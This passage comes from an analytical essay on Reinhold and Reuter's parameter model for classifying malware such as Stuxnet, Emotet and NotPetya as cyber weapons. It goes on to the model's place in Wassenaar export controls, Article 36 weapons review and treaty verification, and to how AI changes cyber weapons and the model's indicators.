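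Stuxnet's "yes" for sparing unrelated systems (P11) is only partly right. The payload did nothing on the wrong equipment, but the malware entered roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, and it passed from one trusted network to the next. It also reported each infected machine to its operators, and Langner concludes from this that the operators expected and accepted the spread.

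None of this changes the overall result. If the four inconsistent parameters and the kill switch all became "partially", Stuxnet would have 13 "yes" answers, 17 "partially" answers and no "no" answers. It would still differ clearly from Emotet, but it would look less like a model case of a controlled weapon. Stuxnet and Emotet are both rated "partially" on steering under the two indicators about control, but this counts against only Emotet in the verdict.

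### Famous cases and hindsight

All three pieces of malware had a reputation before Reinhold and Reuter tested the model on them. Langner calls Stuxnet "history's first true cyber weapon", and McDonald and colleagues write that it became known as the first software threat used as a cyber weapon. Anyone who reads these reports for technical details also reads that judgment. Reinhold and Reuter present the agreement between their results and the public view as support for the model, but they almost certainly knew which answers to expect.

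Hindsight also affected the technical details. Langner worked out Stuxnet's purpose by combining the code with photographs and video from the Natanz control rooms and knowledge of how the plant enriched uranium. The later version gave him the best evidence for identifying the target. Somebody had submitted the older version in 2007 to VirusTotal, a service that antivirus companies use to share suspicious files, but none of the companies understood it. Langner believes that recognising its purpose then would have taken an extreme forensic effort by someone already looking for it.

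A licensing office would have the developer's documents, so the published reports are a poor substitute for an application file. They left out the developer's storage arrangements, which an exporter would have to disclose. They did identify the target, though an exporter might conceal it.

There is some evidence that code alone can identify a weapon. Raymond and colleagues, who worked at West Point, US Cyber Command and a security company, think Iran might have recognised its centrifuges as the target if it had analysed Stuxnet before the damage. But Iran knew its own plant, and developers can hide the target. The payload of Gauss, malware found in 2012, was encrypted with a key derived from its target computer. Researchers still had not decrypted it when Raymond and colleagues wrote. An examiner with only the code of Gauss would have to answer "unknown" to most questions about its effects.

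The choice of cases makes the test easier still. Stuxnet and TRITON both attacked industrial controllers and took great resources to build, while Emotet was a mass-market botnet for Windows. Many questions would be enough on their own to separate the two weapons from Emotet. P2, on tailored code, does so, while P14, on separation from a host system, gets "partially" in all three cases. Emotet differs too much from the other two for the test to show which of the sixteen parameters an authority needs.

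Reinhold and Reuter describe the cases as an illustration and say that sufficient validation would require systematic testing of malware with and without a public reputation as a weapon. Later they go further and claim that the examples show the method to be practical and a valid basis for a conclusion. The claim of practicality is fair, since they answered nearly every question. To show that the method is a valid basis for a conclusion, they would need examiners who didn't know which malware they were assessing, and cases without an obvious answer, such as espionage software. Flame, found in 2012, had a module that let its operators wipe it from infected machines, so it would earn a real "yes" on P10. If its other answers also pointed to a weapon, only the final check on physical harm would keep the model from classifying it as one.

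### Destructive malware without a target

Reinhold and Reuter use the two weapons to derive what they call the core technical features of a possible cyber weapon: it is developed to damage a specific target and its hardware over a long period, with a diverse range of techniques. They then apply these features to NotPetya and presume that it is not a cyber weapon either, but they don't fill in the table for it.

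NotPetya struck in June 2017. It encrypted files as ransomware does, but an article by Matthias Schulze and Reinhold, reprinted in Reinhold's thesis, describes it as an attempt to sabotage computers. NotPetya hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and metro systems, and then companies elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at $200 million to $300 million, and FedEx reported losses of $300 million through its subsidiary TNT Express. A 2017 estimate put total losses at $892 million.

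Reinhold and Reuter say that NotPetya exploited a zero-day, and the thesis repeats this in one chapter and refutes it in another. Microsoft published a fix for the vulnerability in March 2017, and hackers released the stolen EternalBlue exploit in April. When NotPetya spread in June, the flaw was already known, though many organisations had not yet fixed it. The correction helps Reinhold and Reuter's case, because they count zero-days towards classifying malware as a weapon and their absence against it. Without a zero-day, NotPetya looks more like Emotet.

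That also makes the result hard to accept. A program built for sabotage, which stopped work in ministries and cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars, would not count as a cyber weapon because its makers didn't aim it carefully and used a publicly known flaw. Under the model, no amount of damage makes up for carelessness, although a carefully targeted and controlled program can qualify with only modest damage.

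Raymond and colleagues take the opposite view of safeguards. They see expiry dates, target checks and limits on spreading as ways for a state to keep its cyber weapons within the law of war. They expect some states to leave these safeguards out, and want other countries to treat those states like states that ignore the law in other areas. In their account, a tool without safeguards is still a weapon, and a worse one. Arms control has often followed the same reasoning with conventional weapons. States banned anti-personnel mines by treaty largely because a mine explodes whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it.

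Their survey also shows that ordinary malware has had safeguards since the 1980s. The Melissa virus of 1999 sent itself to only 50 entries in each victim's address book, and the first version of the Conficker worm avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting. Programmers add such limits to avoid attention, save the victim's computing power or protect their own country, so a limit on spreading is weak evidence that a military built the tool.

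The best defence of Reinhold and Reuter's result is Sommer and Brown's idea of a weapon as directed force. If every destructive program counted as a weapon, the category would include most ransomware and be of little use in a treaty between states. Criminal law already covers Emotet, and the police dealt with it. Export licensing would not have restrained its operators, because they would not have applied for a licence.

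This works well for Emotet but not for NotPetya. Sabotage on NotPetya's scale is a matter for governments as well as the police, and attackers may well move towards tools like it. Langner expected those who learned from Stuxnet to give up some precision and reliability for scale, by attacking standard equipment that many power stations and chemical plants share. Their tools would be less tailored than Stuxnet and could do more harm. An authority could first decide whether a tool can cause serious damage, and only then use targeting and control to decide what kind of weapon it is. It might then license a carefully aimed tool under strict conditions, but would refuse a licence for one that spreads at random and destroys what it finds.

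## Use in export control and treaties, and the objections to it

Reinhold and Reuter name two offices that could use their model: Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) and the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Department of Commerce. Either office would apply it to an exporter's documents and code before deciding whether to grant a licence. Both already regulate some hacking tools, but their rules leave out much of what the model covers.

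### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

Those rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on common lists of goods. In 2013 they added controls on tools connected with "intrusion software", defined as software specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. An examiner can check for all of this in unused code, so a technical test before use already existed when Reinhold and Reuter set out to design one. But the test is very broad, because a security tester's exploit can meet the definition as easily as a saboteur's, and the software doesn't have to damage anything.

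Reinhold and Reuter mistakenly quote the definition of intrusion software as a description of the regulated goods. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) lists software for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. In its guidelines for exporters, the Council of the European Union (2024) confirms that the control doesn't apply to intrusion software itself.

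This distinction did not reassure security researchers, because the lists also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. In SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 warned that researchers might need a licence to share exploit code across borders. People who find a flaw often report it to an anonymous email address and can't know who will read the message or in which country. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised a similar worry about defenders who exchange botnets' command-and-control tools. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) trace the dispute to the entry's implicit connection with vulnerabilities and exploits, which states had not regulated before.

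*Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools* recounts that the United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, met strong criticism and went back to the other members. In 2017 the members narrowed the controls by exempting technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, adding the words "command and control" to aim the entry at malicious tools, and excluding products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

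### What a licensing office asks for today

The resulting American practice is hard to reconcile with the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, one of the two offices the Darmstadt paper names, published its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* in 2022, the year after the paper appeared. In them, the bureau explains that it does not control exploits and would not ask a company for the technical details of a vulnerability, zero-day or otherwise. Those details are the information the model needs most, because P2, the parameter on code tailored to a target and its vulnerabilities, depends on them.

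The zero-day in the intrusion-testing product's extra module for turbine controllers made the product look more like a weapon under the model, but the American rules do not control the exploit. If the rest of the product encrypts its traffic, it will usually fall under an older entry for encryption, and the newer entry may apply only once the manufacturer removes or disables the encryption. The rules exempt published software, which should include a free toolkit such as Metasploit. A tester who attacks a foreign client's network from a server in the United States exports nothing, because the regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services.

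The licensing office looks closely at the customer. Banks, insurers and hospitals in most countries can receive the controlled tools without a licence, but many foreign governments can't. The exemption also doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Licensing therefore combines a technical list with evidence about the buyer and the intended use. Reinhold and Reuter's model could improve the list, but the office would still need evidence about intent, which they wanted to avoid.

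The model is more promising for the separate American regime for military goods. Bureau of Industry and Security staff note that offensive military exploits may fall under that regime, whose rules take precedence over the bureau's own. A common list of questions about tailoring, reach and effect would help whoever has to decide which exploits are military.

European law also controls surveillance products that appear on no list. An exporter who knows that a customer intends to use such a product for repression or serious violations of human rights must not treat the sale as an ordinary one. The Council of the European Union tells exporters to watch for warning signs, such as advertising that promotes covert surveillance. However, its guidelines do not count intrusion software that modifies a system as a surveillance product. The control is therefore aimed at spying, which the model excludes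 through its final check on physical harm, and does little about the sabotage that the model was designed to recognise.

Every Wassenaar member, including Russia, would have to agree to any new entry. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists that year. But SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, found that a Russian veto had blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU had adopted the proposed controls on their own. A single government or the EU could also introduce the Darmstadt questions on its own. Companies would then face different thresholds in different countries, as Reinhold and Reuter expected.

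### Legal review under Article 36

States also have a duty to examine new weapons before use under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a cyber weapon, military lawyers would want to know whether the operator can direct it at a military target and limit its effects on civilians.

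This review avoids two weaknesses of export licensing. It covers tools that a state makes for itself, and the reviewers work for that state, so they can see the exploits without giving them to a rival. Several of the model's parameters would help the reviewers, especially those on human steering, the kill switch, unrelated systems and the spread of effects. But the protocol doesn't oblige a state to publish the result, so other countries learn little from it.

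The model could do harm if a ministry used it to decide which tools needed a legal review. Indiscriminate software such as NotPetya might escape review, although it is the most likely to break the law of war. Article 36 covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, so a careful lawyer would review such a tool anyway.

### Secret tools and intrusive inspections

The main practical objection to the model is that the most dangerous tools never reach a licensing office. Exports by or for the US government generally need no licence under the rules on hacking tools. Press reports attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and neither government would have applied to BAFA before sending it to Iran. No exporter would have submitted any of the three pieces of malware on which Reinhold and Reuter tested their model for a licence.

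A treaty could in theory require states to open their cyber arsenals to inspection, but unlike counting missiles, inspecting cyber weapons would make many of them useless. An inspector who reads a zero-day exploit learns the vulnerability, and can have it fixed at home or use it against others. The inspected state would also have to reveal parts of its defences. Even then, it could keep a copy of the weapon on another computer or in a country outside the treaty.

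Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge part of this problem. They reasonably limit the model to authorities with a legal right to request documents and code, and warn that the material is probably secret. Besides export control, they suggest using the model when a government decides whether to keep a vulnerability or report it to the manufacturer. They also write that the necessary political will exists in arms control, but offer little evidence for it. A military cyber command isn't seeking permission to sell, so it lacks a company's reason to accept scrutiny.

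In his thesis, Reinhold looks for ways around the secrecy. One is to monitor things that a state can't easily hide, such as a facility's power supply, cooling, staff and network connections. Many facilities already record their network traffic for security, and inspectors could use the same records if the state stored them in a form that nobody could alter. Such monitoring might reveal a large build-up or unusual activity, but it would not identify a particular cyber weapon, and a small team might not need a special building.

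Another proposal, ExTRUST, which Reinhold developed with colleagues, lets states compare their stocks of vulnerabilities in secret and find the ones they have in common. If a rival already holds the same vulnerability, keeping it leaves a state's own computers exposed, so both have a reason to get it fixed. ExTRUST deals with the secrecy problem more directly than the assessment model does, but it can't show whether a state has built a weapon from a vulnerability, or force a state to enter the vulnerabilities it values most.

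### The interview study of 2023

In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) compared the research literature with interviews of ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland to identify obstacles to cyber arms control. They held the interviews online in December 2021 and January 2022, following a loose set of questions. They sorted the anonymised transcripts by topic, using 13 categories from the literature and six they added while reading.

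More than half of the experts raised the lack of a definition. Some considered the problem unsolvable, and one said that there were no cyber weapons, only exploits, vulnerabilities and technology that people could exploit. Another thought a definition possible but extremely difficult, because a technical specification hardly shows "what is good and what is bad", an objection that applies directly to the Darmstadt model.

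The experts cited problems of definition and a lack of political will much more often than any other obstacle. They said governments are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them and don't want to give up an advantage that a rival might secretly keep. Spies and soldiers also use much the same software and knowledge of vulnerabilities, so a limit on weapons could restrict espionage, which states value and largely tolerate. On verification, the experts said that a laptop may be enough to build a weapon and that adequate inspections would be too intrusive for most governments to accept.

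Reinhold and colleagues don't present these views as a consensus. Most of the ten experts interviewed had a background in political science, all came from the Global North, and some had written the literature that the study compared their answers with. No second person checked how the transcripts had been sorted. The interview guide reprinted in Reinhold's thesis begins with six questions about autonomous weapons, apparently from a different project, before turning to cyber arms control. The study gives a useful list of objections, but ten interviews can't establish how widely experts share them.

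### Banning uses or controlling tools

Helene Pleil, then at the Digital Society Institute of the ESMT Berlin business school, concluded in the school's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024) that neither controls on cyber weapons nor other technological regulation of cyberspace would work, and that states should concentrate on "banning certain actions". Reinhold and Reuter co-wrote the 2023 study, which contains almost the same sentence, so they endorsed a conclusion that seems to reject the purpose of their own model.

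Reinhold reprinted both papers in his thesis, where he defends the model as a key tool for any approach to regulation. He suggests that gaps in technical knowledge led some of the experts to misjudge what was feasible, and his examples include the belief that nobody can define a cyber weapon. That is a fair answer to that belief, since the model at least offers a procedure for reaching a definition. But it doesn't answer the experts who doubt that governments would submit to inspections. More technical knowledge might even strengthen their doubts, because an inspector who understood an exploit could also use it.

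Reinhold's better argument is that a small gain in security is worth having, and that modest agreements can make later ones easier. This supports a narrower role for the model, in national export licensing. Licensing doesn't require one state to inspect another's arsenal, and a licensing officer can't use a ban on certain uses to classify a product that nobody has used. The 2023 conclusion is therefore a serious objection to using the model as the basis for a treaty on military stockpiles, but a much weaker objection to its use by an export office.

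States can also use both approaches together. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the interviewers discussed with the experts, prohibits chemicals according to what a state intends to use them for, but it also has lists of particular chemicals and an inspection system. A cyber agreement could similarly ban attacks on hospitals or power stations while its members used technical lists to control exports.

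Under a ban on uses, the victim has the difficult task of identifying the attacker and convincing other governments. The 2023 study's assessment of this is optimistic because investigators now regularly trace attacks that experts once thought untraceable. But in another chapter of the thesis, on Russian operations, Sven Herpig and Reinhold explain that states often can't publish the intelligence behind an accusation without exposing their sources. A rule based on purpose would also bring back disputes about intent.

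Diplomacy has mostly focused on behaviour. A United Nations working group on cyber security finished its work in July 2025, and states agreed to replace it with a permanent forum starting in 2026. In these talks, states have agreed on voluntary norms and confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, but have not adopted a binding definition of a cyber weapon. The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, deals with the market for commercial intrusion tools. In April 2025 its participants issued a voluntary code of practice for states. It covers how governments buy, use and regulate such tools, so the Darmstadt questions would fit better there than in a disarmament treaty. A government could require suppliers to answer them before it buys their tools.

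### What AI does to cyber weapons and to the indicators

Reinhold and Reuter (2022), in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to make arms control harder. Many cyber tools are modular, so a developer can add an AI component without rebuilding the rest. Militaries have a strong reason to add one, because there is more and more data to process and less time to react. However, operators may be unable to reconstruct why the software chose a target or action, and in a fast exchange they would have no time to check. Two governments close to war might then be unable to explain to each other what their own systems had done.

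AI could also make it harder to identify an attacker. A badly trained system might be misled by false evidence, and an attacker who obtained the defender's model and training data could work out how to mislead it. On arms control, Reinhold and Reuter add that AI systems are as easy to copy as other software, and that an inspector has only the owner's declaration to tell civilian systems from military ones. They suggest that controls on training data might be a starting point.

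These changes expose a weakness in the 2021 model. If software chooses its own route through a network, the answer on human steering (P9) moves towards "no", and assured reliability (P13) becomes harder to demonstrate. The model would then rate the tool as less like a weapon, although the loss of human control may make it more dangerous. An AI component might also recognise hospitals and other unrelated systems better than fixed rules can, which would improve the answer on P11. An examiner would need to test the tool on many different networks, because reading the code would reveal little about its choices.

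Reinhold and Reuter also see ways for AI to help. Developers reuse and adapt code, so a search for exact copies misses modified versions of a known weapon. An AI system could detect these by estimating how closely two samples match. This would help investigators follow the spread of a tool they already have a sample of. It would be less reliable with a new weapon that resembles nothing in the collection, as was true of Stuxnet when it appeared.

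Their more ambitious idea is a sealed AI system that examines a state's software and reports only whether it "is or is not a weapon". The state would not have to show its code to the other side, which addresses the secrecy problem. The cryptographic seal would show only whether anyone had changed the system since the parties approved it. The parties would still have to agree on examples of weapons for its training, and therefore on the definition they lack. A yes-or-no answer also fits badly with the 2021 model, which leaves the verdict to an authority.

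The chapter predates recent progress in using AI to find software flaws. In August 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws and wrote fixes. They found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organisers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI models have become considerably more capable since then. A tool's use of a previously unknown flaw is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2021 that a state or another wealthy organisation built it.

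Indicator I5, which partly measures how unusual a tool's exploits are, loses the most reliability. A criminal group with a capable AI model may now find a zero-day that once required a specialist team. Defenders can use the same models, so secret flaws may not last as long, and attackers will have more reason to build tools whose exploits are easy to replace. That would make the update mechanism in P4 more common in ordinary criminal malware as well.

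P2 holds up better because it combines evidence about the exploit with evidence of how well the malware fits its target. Stuxnet showed such a fit because its code described the equipment at Natanz. Finding a flaw in Windows doesn't tell an attacker how a particular plant has arranged its centrifuges. AI may help to analyse stolen plans, but the attacker still has to obtain them. An examiner should therefore record the rarity of the exploit separately from the knowledge of the target, and give that knowledge more weight.
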